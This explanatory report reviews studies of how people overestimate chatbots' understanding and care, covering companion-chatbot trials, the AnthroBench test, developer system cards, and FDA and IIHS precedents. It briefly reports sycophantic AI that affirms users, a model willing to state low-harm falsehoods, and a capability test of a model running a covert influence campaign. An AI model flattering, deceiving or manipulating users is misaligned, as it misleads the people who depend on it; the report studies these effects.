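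More trust isn't always a mistake. When Kadambi and colleagues made a chatbot more competent, its answers presumably improved, so people had good reason to trust it more. Both b and s rose, and without measuring s we can't tell whether the signed gap grew or shrank. The voice and visible-thinking experiments are better evidence about overestimation because they changed the presentation but not the quality of the answers.

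Which belief a developer should measure depends on the harm. If the concern is users relying on wrong factual answers, beliefs about the AI's intelligence or reasoning are better candidates than beliefs about its emotions, which didn't predict reliance as the others did. If the concern is users revealing too much, beliefs about the AI's feelings may matter more, since people wrote more to "Sam" and also credited it with more feeling. The developer would also need to measure how much users reveal.

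Human-like design may not attract users. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports on 140 people aged 60 to 89 in Singapore who tried a companion chatbot. Those who found it more human-like were less inclined to use it, while those who found its responses genuine were more inclined to. These are only correlations, but a company could test the effect of human-like design by offering older users a less human-like version and seeing how many keep using it.

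## Experiments on feeling understood and cared for

People can feel understood by a chatbot without believing that it understands them. Experiments on emotional support usually measure only the feeling, so a high score for comfort isn't evidence that anyone has overestimated the chatbot.

### The same reply from a person or an AI

Researchers can test whether feeling understood depends on a belief by keeping the words the same and changing who people think wrote them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied the real author and the stated author separately. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. These two effects seem to have been about the same size, since *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt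 equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote every reply, and the researchers changed only whether the reply was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds, supposedly while an AI or another participant wrote back. People found the reply more empathic when they thought a person had written it. They rated it lower if they suspected that the person had used AI.

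Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with 272 people. The replies averaged 9.2 out of 10 for empathy among people who thought a human had written them and 8.5 among people who thought an AI had (d = 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original). An AI had written all the replies, so the first group's belief was false. That belief made the replies seem more empathic, but they kept most of their score without it.

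These experiments compared "a person wrote this" with "an AI wrote this". Users of companion chatbots already know that they are talking to an AI, so the experiments don't show what would happen if those users stopped believing that the AI cared about them.

The label seems to matter more for feeling cared for than for feeling understood. In Zhao's replication, people who thought an AI had replied rated the reply clearly lower on sharing their feelings and on caring about them. The drop for understanding them was smaller and not statistically significant, although Zhao doesn't report whether the three drops differed reliably. Rubin and colleagues also found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared emotion and care. People may accept that an AI has described their situation correctly but still doubt that it cares about them.

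Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the AI label made advice seem less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28), but no harder to understand. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) had 307 people rate ten answers, all written by a language model, from the dating profile of a possible partner. Whether the profile supposedly belonged to a human or an AI had no significant effect on how close people felt to the partner or how interested they were. Closeness and interest depended instead on how good and how human-like people found the answers.

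The task may explain much of the difference. Rubin and colleagues' participants had just confided something and were waiting for a response, so it mattered to them whether anyone was listening. The people reading dating profiles hadn't confided anything. They also rated closeness and interest instead of empathy, and the medical study shows that a label can change one rating without changing another. The difference could also be due to chance. Zhao calculated that a study needs about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3, so a study of 307 people could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on medical advice.

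The label may also matter less as people get used to AI. The replication showed no sign of this, since its effect was larger than the original study's, but its participants were also much older. All of these studies measured first impressions, and the label's effect could wear off after a month of conversations.

### The comfort of not being judged

Thinking that a reply comes from an AI can also make it more comforting. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, first asked 199 US adults to rate what they expect of humans and AI systems on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, participants rated the capacity for empathy at 6.41 for humans and 2.69 for AI, and the capacity to judge people negatively at 6.20 for humans and 3.76 for AI.

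They then had 600 people imagine arriving late for work and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about this to either a coworker or an AI system, and both groups heard the same recorded reply. Those who thought it came from an AI worried less about what the listener thought of them (3.00 compared with 3.45 on a five-point scale) and were less anxious (3.19 compared with 3.73). The difference persisted in a second study, where the human was a stranger from a support hotline, and in a third, where people talked about their own experiences with a real person or a real AI.

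In these studies, people apparently felt better because they thought the AI had less of a mind. Someone who came to believe that her chatbot was forming opinions about her might lose that comfort, so correcting that belief could sometimes make the chatbot more comforting. However, the upsets were minor, and everyone received support from either an AI or a human, so the studies don't show how AI support compares with no support.

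People also seem poor at predicting what will comfort them. *The AI empathy paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, describes four studies in which participants chose a human's reply over one from ChatGPT 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies as more empathetic. Raveendhran and Foulk cite similar work by De Freitas and colleagues, in which users underestimated how much a companion app would ease their loneliness. A developer who looked only for overestimates would miss these errors.

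### A month of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Each person used one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and had one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything they liked), making nine conditions.

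The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use, and emotional dependence, which covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. The table shows the estimated differences after four weeks, adjusted for participants' starting levels and daily time on ChatGPT.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
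| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |

These differences are very small. They are also less reliable than random assignment suggests, because people with a voice version used ChatGPT for longer, and adjusting for usage time when the version affects it can distort the comparison. But they don't support the idea that the most human-like version would make people the most dependent.

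People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the four-week trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Since they chose how long to use it, this may reflect who they were or what was happening in their lives rather than an effect of ChatGPT. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but so did socialising, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

The trial can't show whether people's initial beliefs about ChatGPT predicted these outcomes, because Fang and colleagues asked about those beliefs only at the end. At that point, people who thought ChatGPT shared their emotions were more dependent on it, while people who thought it recognised their troubles and expressed concern socialised more with other people. The belief about concern is largely accurate, since ChatGPT does write concerned replies, but the belief about shared emotions is more likely to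 overestimate ChatGPT. A single score for "perceived empathy" would have combined the two. However, both associations were weak, and becoming dependent on a chatbot may lead people to think it shares their feelings.

### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

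People who saw Replika as more human-like were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But seeing it as human-like was not significantly related to their scores on a separate 18-question scale of social health. Either Replika helped in ways that the scale did not detect, or people who liked Replika gave it too much credit. Participants also anthropomorphised the word games, and those who did so more reported that the games had a greater effect on their social lives (a correlation of 0.33), which suggests that some people simply give higher ratings.

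Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants about AI in general before the trial began. People who already thought AI had more agency, meaning a capacity to plan and act, later saw Replika as more human-like. So did people who said they wanted company or support, though loneliness made no detectable difference. The trial doesn't show that initial beliefs about AI predicted later loneliness or social health.

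Guingrich and Graziano (2023), in *Chatbots as Social Companions*, had earlier surveyed 82 Replika users, most of whom said the chatbot helped their social lives. Users who saw it as more conscious reported more benefit. The trial found the same pattern in participants' reports but no benefit at the group level.

### Making a model friendlier

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot's behaviour more precisely, by altering the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. They made five versions, ranging from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. The friendliest versions expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and talked about themselves. Then 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

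| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Thinking that AI seems conscious | +11.0 points |
| Thinking that AI really is conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health | No detectable effect |
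| Social health | No detectable effect |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that a friendlier manner changes beliefs about AI as well as feelings towards it. A single conversation had no detectable effect on whether people thought AI really was conscious, so a developer who tested users for ten minutes would have missed the change. The researchers asked about consciousness only at the end, so we can't tell whether the people whose beliefs changed most were also the ones who became attached.

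Over the four weeks, people came to feel less understood and sadder when conversations ended, though most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Attachment can evidently grow even as people feel less understood. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

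Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants a version that could draw on their earlier conversations. These participants rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.0 among participants whose version couldn't do this. Within the group without memory, people with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than the others rated theirs. Friendliness alone therefore seems to have made people overestimate what the AI knew about them, though by "personalised" some may only have meant that it responded well to what they had just typed.

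### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot eases loneliness depends on what people would otherwise do. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion chatbot briefly relieved loneliness, mainly by making people feel heard. It relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students in which only those who texted another student became less lonely. Daily conversations with a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence in a journal. The review notes that the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

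In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

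The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. The result is interesting mainly because 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. An AI can therefore make people lonelier even if nobody believes it cares, and correcting beliefs about care wouldn't prevent this.

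Feeling understood can still affect whom people turn to. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied AI that readily affirms what users say. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When people could choose between styles of AI, most picked the affirming one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. A developer that trained a model to maximise this feeling could make its users worse off, whatever they believed about the model.

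### Would correcting the belief take away the comfort?

This evidence can be read as showing that people are put at risk by mistakenly believing a chatbot cares. *Tool or Companion?* describes users taking simulated empathy for a genuine emotional response. Someone who makes that mistake may depend on the chatbot in a crisis or see less of her friends. The trials support parts of this reading. Friendlier models increase attachment and belief in AI consciousness, and affirming ones draw people away from their friends. But none of the trials changed only the belief that an AI cares and then measured harm. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, concludes that researchers have documented dependency in some groups but have not established how much of it chatbots cause in the population.

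On the other reading, the comfort is real, and people who lose the belief could lose the comfort too. The label experiments partly support this, because people found a reply more empathic when they wrongly thought a person had written it. But they still gave high ratings to replies they attributed to an AI, and in Raveendhran and Foulk's studies the AI label made people less anxious. Most of the comfort from brief support after a minor upset doesn't seem to depend on believing that anyone cares. This may not be true for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

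How comforted people feel also doesn't determine how valuable the support is. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that a parent's empathy can be valuable to a child whatever the child thinks of it. It also seems that a chatbot's support can fall short even when a user believes that it cares, because that belief doesn't enable the chatbot to contact anyone if it otherwise couldn't.

A randomised trial could help decide between the two readings. Researchers would recruit regular users of a companion chatbot and ask them separately whether they feel understood, whether they think the chatbot cares about them, and what they expect it to do. For example, users could estimate how likely the chatbot is to alert someone if they write that they are in danger, or to check on them if they stop writing for a week.

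The researchers would test what the product does in each case. They would give a random half of the users an accurate account of it, and the other half something equally long on another subject. They would first have to check that the account had changed what users expected, since Chen and colleagues' short videos about how language models work didn't detectably lower people's ratings of the models' mental capacities. Over the next few months they would record loneliness, time spent with other people, and whom users turned to when something went wrong. Periodic reminders that the user is talking to an AI, which some laws require, would be a poor substitute for the account because most of these users already know that.

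| | Risky behaviour falls | Risky behaviour doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| **Comfort doesn't change** | The belief was a harmful error, and correcting it costs users little | The belief made little difference either way |
| **Comfort falls** | Both readings are partly right, and someone has to weigh the harm against the comfort | Correcting the belief only made users feel worse |

A third group could read that the chatbot has no feelings, but be told nothing about what it does. That claim is harder to establish than claims about the chatbot's behavior, and it may be the one that hurts users. Ana, the invented user who thought there was a 60% chance that her chatbot would alert someone, could learn that it never will, save a friend's number in her phone, and still find the chatbot comforting to talk to.

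## Automated tests and what developers report at release

A developer can't follow users for months before every release. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. An automated test is much faster, because software holds the conversations and scores the replies. But it measures the model's behaviour as a proxy for users' beliefs, so its value depends on how well the behaviour predicts those beliefs.

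### How AnthroBench works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford introduced a test called AnthroBench in *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models*. It looks for 14 behaviours that may lead people to see a chatbot as human-like:

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, a personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
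| Claims about internal states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to have a body | A physical form, movement, senses |
| Building a relationship with the user | Empathy, validation, relatability, calling the user a friend or partner |

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, 30 for each category, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?"
2. A language model adapted each question to eight scenarios, two each about friendship, life coaching, careers and general planning. This gave 120 × 8 = 960 opening prompts.
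3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user. It sent each prompt to the model under test and kept the conversation going until that model had replied five times, which produced 4,800 replies.
4. Three judge models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, decided whether each reply showed each behaviour. Each judge answered yes or no three times, and its more common answer became its vote.
5. A behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three judges voted yes. Pronouns needed no judge, because software can count them.

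In one conversation, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the chatbot copes, and it replies that taking deep breaths has helped. Suppose three judges each answer three times whether this reply claims a body. One answers yes twice and no once, another answers yes every time, and the third answers no every time. Each judge's majority answer is its vote, so the reply counts as claiming a body by two votes to one.

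The test produces a profile of how often each behaviour occurs. The four models tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) had similar profiles. All four used first-person pronouns and validated the user's feelings or opinions in more than half of their replies. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. These models date from 2024, so the profiles are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now, but anyone can run the test on a newer model.

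For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first reply. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed at least half of the conversations in which those behaviours occurred. This is a good reason to test longer conversations, but it doesn't show that chatbots become more human-like as a conversation goes on. Suppose a behaviour has the same chance *p* of occurring in every reply. The share of its first appearances that come after the first of five replies is

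1 − p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

If p is 10%, the share is 76%, even though nothing has changed during the conversation. The share would likewise be above 50% for any behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 48% of replies.

The researchers also found that when a reply contained human-like behaviour, the next reply was more likely to contain it too. This could be because the behaviour builds on itself, or because some conversations, such as a chat about becoming friends, invite it throughout.

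### The judges and the simulated user

To check the judges, the researchers had 37 professional raters label 924 exchanges, with three raters per exchange. In this table, alpha measures the raters' agreement after allowing for chance (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Precision is roughly the share of the judges' combined labels that matched those of most raters.

| Behaviour | How often raters agreed | Alpha | Judges' precision |
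|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Validation | 70% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Calling the user a friend or partner | 96% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The last row looks odd because so few replies called the user a friend or partner. Raters could agree almost every time by answering no, and alpha heavily discounts that kind of agreement.

AnthroBench measures empathy worst, although it is the behaviour closest to users' beliefs about an AI's understanding and care. Better judge models would help only a little. People agree on what counts as empathy barely more often than chance, so there is no settled answer for a judge to match. The test works much better on a chatbot's claims to have had a childhood, but popular chatbots seldom make them.

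Crowdworkers who read 290 of the conversations rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots. But a simulated user can write like a person without asking the questions real users ask or coming back every night for a month.

The researchers also tried other models as the user, and told the simulated user to be needy or argumentative. The order of the four categories stayed the same, with relationship-building the most common, but the frequencies of individual behaviours varied. The stable order supports the general description of these chatbots, but the varying frequencies make the test less reliable for a developer who wants to know whether a new release is slightly more human-like than the last one.

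### Two extreme versions of one chatbot

AnthroBench's developers checked their automated test against real people, which most builders of such tests don't do. They recruited 1,101 adults and randomly assigned each to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They told one version that it was sentient, had a body and could make friends, and that it should agree if a user asked it to go for a run. They told the other not to use "I", express empathy or validate anyone's feelings. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

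Participants then filled in the Godspeed anthropomorphism questionnaire, without its item about movement:

| Item (1 to 5) | Highly human-like version | Minimally human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Fake to natural | 4.20 | 3.71 |
| Artificial to lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 |
| Machine-like to human-like | 3.99 | 3.01 |
| Unconscious to conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| Average | 4.00 | 3.25 |

If we picked at random one person from each group, the one who had used the highly human-like version would give the higher score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Participants also wrote a short description of the chatbot. By AnthroScore, the median description from the highly human-like group was about four times as likely to frame the chatbot as human as non-human, compared with three times in the other group.

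This is good evidence that the 14 behaviours, taken together, affect how human-like a chatbot seems. It doesn't show that AnthroBench can rank ordinary releases. The four released models had similar profiles, so the differences a developer would care about are far smaller than the one in this experiment, and a test that detects a large difference may still miss small ones.

The experiment also changed every behaviour at once, so it can't show how much each one matters. That makes little difference when one version shows more of everything. It matters a great deal when one release does more of one thing and less of another. Here are two invented releases, with the number of replies out of 100 that show each behaviour:

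| | Validates the user | Claims to have feelings | Simple total | Total if a claim of feelings counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 70 | 2 | 72 | 80 |
| Release B | 55 | 8 | 63 | 95 |

Release A is more human-like if all behaviors count equally, but Release B is more human-like if claims of feelings affect people five times as much as validation does. Nobody knows the right weights. AnthroBench avoids choosing them by reporting a separate score for each behavior, but a developer choosing between A and B still needs to know how much each behavior matters.

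Both versions in the experiment also used the same underlying model, whereas two real releases may differ in how smoothly a conversation flows or how quickly they answer. AnthroBench measures neither, though people in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country study often mentioned both.

A better validation would have people talk to perhaps ten ordinary releases, then check whether their ratings ranked the releases in the same order as the test scores. The closest study so far is a pilot, *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*. Its researchers built three chatbots, scored them with an automated measure of anthropomorphism, and asked people for their impressions, which did not align well with the scores. With only three chatbots, this result is a reason for caution about automated scores in general, but it doesn't refute AnthroBench. Perfect agreement wouldn't have proved much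 either, since two random rankings of three chatbots match one time in six.

Even a test that predicted Godspeed scores perfectly would not measure how far users overestimate a chatbot, because the design experiments showed that a chatbot can seem more human without people trusting it more or thinking it more intelligent. None of the 14 behaviours concerns what the chatbot remembers about the user.

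### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Developers describe their tests in a system card, a report that they publish with a new model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of emotional reliance that the company added to its baseline safety tests in October 2025. Language models check whether ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on, or attachment to, ChatGPT. The August 2025 version of the default model passed 50.7% of the time, and the October version passed 97.6%. On a similar test, which covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the pass rate rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

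These are large improvements in how ChatGPT replies. OpenAI built the tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so the results don't mean that half of the August replies to ordinary users encouraged dependence. They also don't show that anyone became less dependent, which would require following users, as Fang and colleagues did in their four-week trial of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a set of tests for users under 18 in six categories, one of which is emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI trained Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. For users of every age, the policy is that it should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. The tests score how well the replies follow these rules, so a conversation could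 pass even if the teenager in it is convinced that the chatbot loves her.

Anthropic's tests of user wellbeing concentrate on crises. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating. An Anthropic page about earlier models reports how often they responded appropriately in simulated or real conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also tests whether a model can put a conversation back on course after something has started to go wrong, using real conversations that users have shared.

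These tests have found problems. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that new instructions in the claude.ai app largely dealt with the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5.

| System card | Tests closest to users' beliefs | What they score | Study of what users think the system understands, remembers or cares about |
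|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | Emotional reliance, mental health | Model's replies | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Emotional reliance, for under-18s | Model's replies | None in its chapter on model safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Suicide and self-harm, disordered eating | Model's replies | None in its list of contents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | User wellbeing, mental health | Model's replies | None in its summary of safeguards tests |

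The comparison leaves out Google and Meta, whose practices may differ. A study of users could also appear elsewhere in these long documents, though these are the places where a reader would expect to find one. The Fable 5.1 card has a 27-page chapter on the model's own welfare, including interviews with the model about how it perceives its circumstances, but the card's table of contents lists no interviews with users about how they perceive the model.

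Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic reports testing how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell in a range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. The same caution seems right for a test of users' beliefs that involves no real users.

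Anthropic has also asked people what they believe about a model, though about a different capacity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a part of the Claude Mythos 5.2 card that describes teams using the model on two research problems, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, so the participants seem to have been right. This is close to the method a study of overattribution needs, which is to compare people's beliefs about a model with an independent estimate. Participants in such an exercise could also predict what the model will remember when they come back the next day.

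### How a model can pass while its users are wrong

In the AnthroBench experiment, the minimally human-like version of Gemini was instructed never to imply that it was sentient or had emotions, and its profile showed far fewer of the 14 behaviours than ordinary Gemini's. Its users still gave it an average of 3.23 on the scale from unconscious to conscious, slightly above the midpoint. Even if some of them used "conscious" loosely, a developer who concluded from the profile that users saw the chatbot as a mere machine would have been wrong.

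One reason is that tests score what a model writes, so they can miss a false belief that the model doesn't correct. Suppose Ana writes that she feels safer knowing the chatbot would alert someone if she were in danger. It replies that wanting to feel safe makes sense, and asks whether there is a friend she could call tonight. The reply would probably pass a test of emotional reliance, because it is kind, makes no false claim and points her towards another person. But Ana still thinks the chatbot would probably alert someone, and it wouldn't. AnthroBench would probably count the reply as validation, but the problem is the missing correction. Its judges have instructions to take replies at face value and not to draw inferences, so they can't mark the reply down for failing to correct her.

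Other beliefs depend on parts of the product that can't be checked by testing the model alone. OpenAI runs its main tests of difficult conversations on the model without the product's surrounding safeguards, which is a sensible way to find out whether the model itself behaves well. But whether ChatGPT takes account of a user's nut allergy next month also depends on its memory feature. A friendly line such as "let me know how it goes tomorrow" can also suggest that the chatbot will remember today's conversation. Of AnthroBench's 14 behaviours, this line plainly matches only the use of a first-person pronoun, which is unrelated to memory.

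Users also form beliefs about an AI before they type anything. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card describes a later product, a set of agents called dots, as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything". Anyone who took "handle everything" literally would overestimate dots, however modest their replies were. Chen and colleagues' companion video also changed people's beliefs, even though the models stayed the same.

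A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also change the replies. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it knew to be false, if it judged them to be low-harm. A companion app might want the model to say "I missed you today", which could look low-harm in a single message. A good score for the model in its developer's own app would therefore be weak evidence of what the companion app's users come to believe.

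The gap can grow while the scores improve. When the October 2025 update nearly doubled ChatGPT's emotional-reliance score, accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%. Users' signed gap rose by two percentage points if their confidence in answers to such questions didn't change, and by more if the update made ChatGPT seem more thoughtful and their confidence rose. OpenAI reported the accuracy but not the confidence, so the actual change in the gap is unknown.

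A model can also fail an output test when its users understand it correctly. If a model playing a character in a romance tells the user it has missed her and calls her its partner, it would score high on AnthroBench for both. But if the user knows she is writing fiction, she hasn't overestimated the model. Removing those lines would improve the model's AnthroBench profile but make her story worse.

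Automated tests are still worth running because developers can repeat them throughout training. AnthroBench needs 561,600 judgments for each model, but the judges were so consistent that its developers suggest asking each of them once instead of three times, which would cut the number to 187,200. An AI developer could use the test to notice that a new version had started claiming to have feelings, then ask a few hundred people who had used that version what they expected it to do. After several releases, the developer could check whether the test scores had predicted users' expectations.

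## Precedents in other products and current AI rules

Some industries routinely ask a few hundred people what they expect of a product. US drug companies do this for medicines they want to sell without a prescription, and car-safety organisations have studied what drivers think driver-assistance systems can do. AI laws mostly just require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

### Drug labels

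Someone who buys a medicine without a prescription has no doctor to correct a misunderstanding, so the label has to be clear on its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore require a company to run a label-comprehension study, in which people read the proposed label and answer questions about it. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives nonbinding recommendations for these studies.

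The company should sample anyone who might use the drug, whether or not they are interested in it, and exclude very few people. The sample should include people who read poorly, in roughly the same proportion as in the US adult population. The company identifies them with a short reading test, because years of schooling don't reliably show how well someone reads.

Many of the questions ask people to apply the label to someone else, such as a pregnant woman who wants to take the drug. A person who guesses between "okay" and "not okay" will be right half the time, so the interviewer also asks why. The guidance warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because it sounds responsible and people who don't know the answer will pick it. A survey about chatbots could have the same problem if it offered "no, it's only a machine" as an option.

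Before the study starts, the company chooses the messages that would do most damage if people misunderstood them. It sets a target for each one, and the target should reflect how serious a mistake would be. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to be above the target. If a share *p* of *n* people understand a message, that lower end is approximately

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

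If 90% of 700 people understand the label, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 87.8%, so the label would pass a target of 85% and fail a target of 90%.

The FDA ran one of these studies itself, for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Manufacturers had said that having to do such studies discouraged them from applying to sell it without a prescription, so the FDA wrote a model label and paid contractors to test it. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* gives the results of the contractors' 2018 interviews with 710 people, including 430 opioid users and their friends and relatives, and 237 people with low literacy. Each person read the label, imagined using the drug on a friend and talked through what they would do. The interviewer then asked about a series of overdose scenarios.

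| Message | Target | Understood it | Lower end of interval | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug treats opioid overdose | 80% | 96.5% | 94.9% | Yes |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% | 92.6% | Yes |
| Check the person | 85% | 95.8% | 94.0% | Yes |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% | 96.9% | Yes |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% | 87.9% | No |
| Repeat the dose if needed | 85% | 93.8% | 91.8% | Yes |
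| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% | 88.8% | Yes |
| Check, give a dose and call 911 (all three) | 85% | 81.1% | 78.0% | No |

The label failed on the message the FDA considered most important. For it to pass with 710 people, about 92% of them would have had to understand that they should call 911 immediately. People with normal literacy did much better than those with low literacy (94.7% correct versus 81.4%), which the overall figure doesn't show.

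The interviewers recorded what people said, so the reviewers could see what went wrong. Of the 69 people who got it wrong, 25 never mentioned 911 when they talked through the steps. The other 44 would have called, but only after waiting, or only if the person did (or didn't) wake up. One reviewer suggested that some people may avoid calling 911 because they fear getting into trouble, which better label wording might not fix.

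The FDA accepted the label anyway. Its reviewers reasoned that a drug whose users mostly call for help would save many more lives than no drug. They recommended that manufacturers try clearer wording about 911, but allowed them to keep the original if nothing worked better. They also argued that understanding was higher than the score, since 22 of the 69 people mentioned calling 911 in answer to later questions. Counting those 22 would raise the score to 93.4%, enough to pass, but they may not have known to call 911 immediately.

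Accepting the label seems right for a drug that can stop someone dying within minutes. But the FDA had written the label and wanted the drug in shops, and a target is less of a constraint if the regulator can waive it after seeing the results. It helps that the FDA set the target in advance and published the failure, so anyone who disagrees can see what it waived. According to an FDA presentation, a later application to sell naloxone without a prescription included a validated label and a study in which people simulated using the product.

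### Driver assistance

Many new cars can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver still has to watch the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, tested whether the names of these systems mislead people. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that more than 2,000 drivers each answered questions about two of five names, chosen at random. IIHS didn't tell them which company made each system or anything else about it.

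About "Autopilot", Tesla's name, 48% of the people asked thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. The 6% may be the more worrying figure, because falling asleep while driving is far more dangerous than briefly letting go of the wheel.

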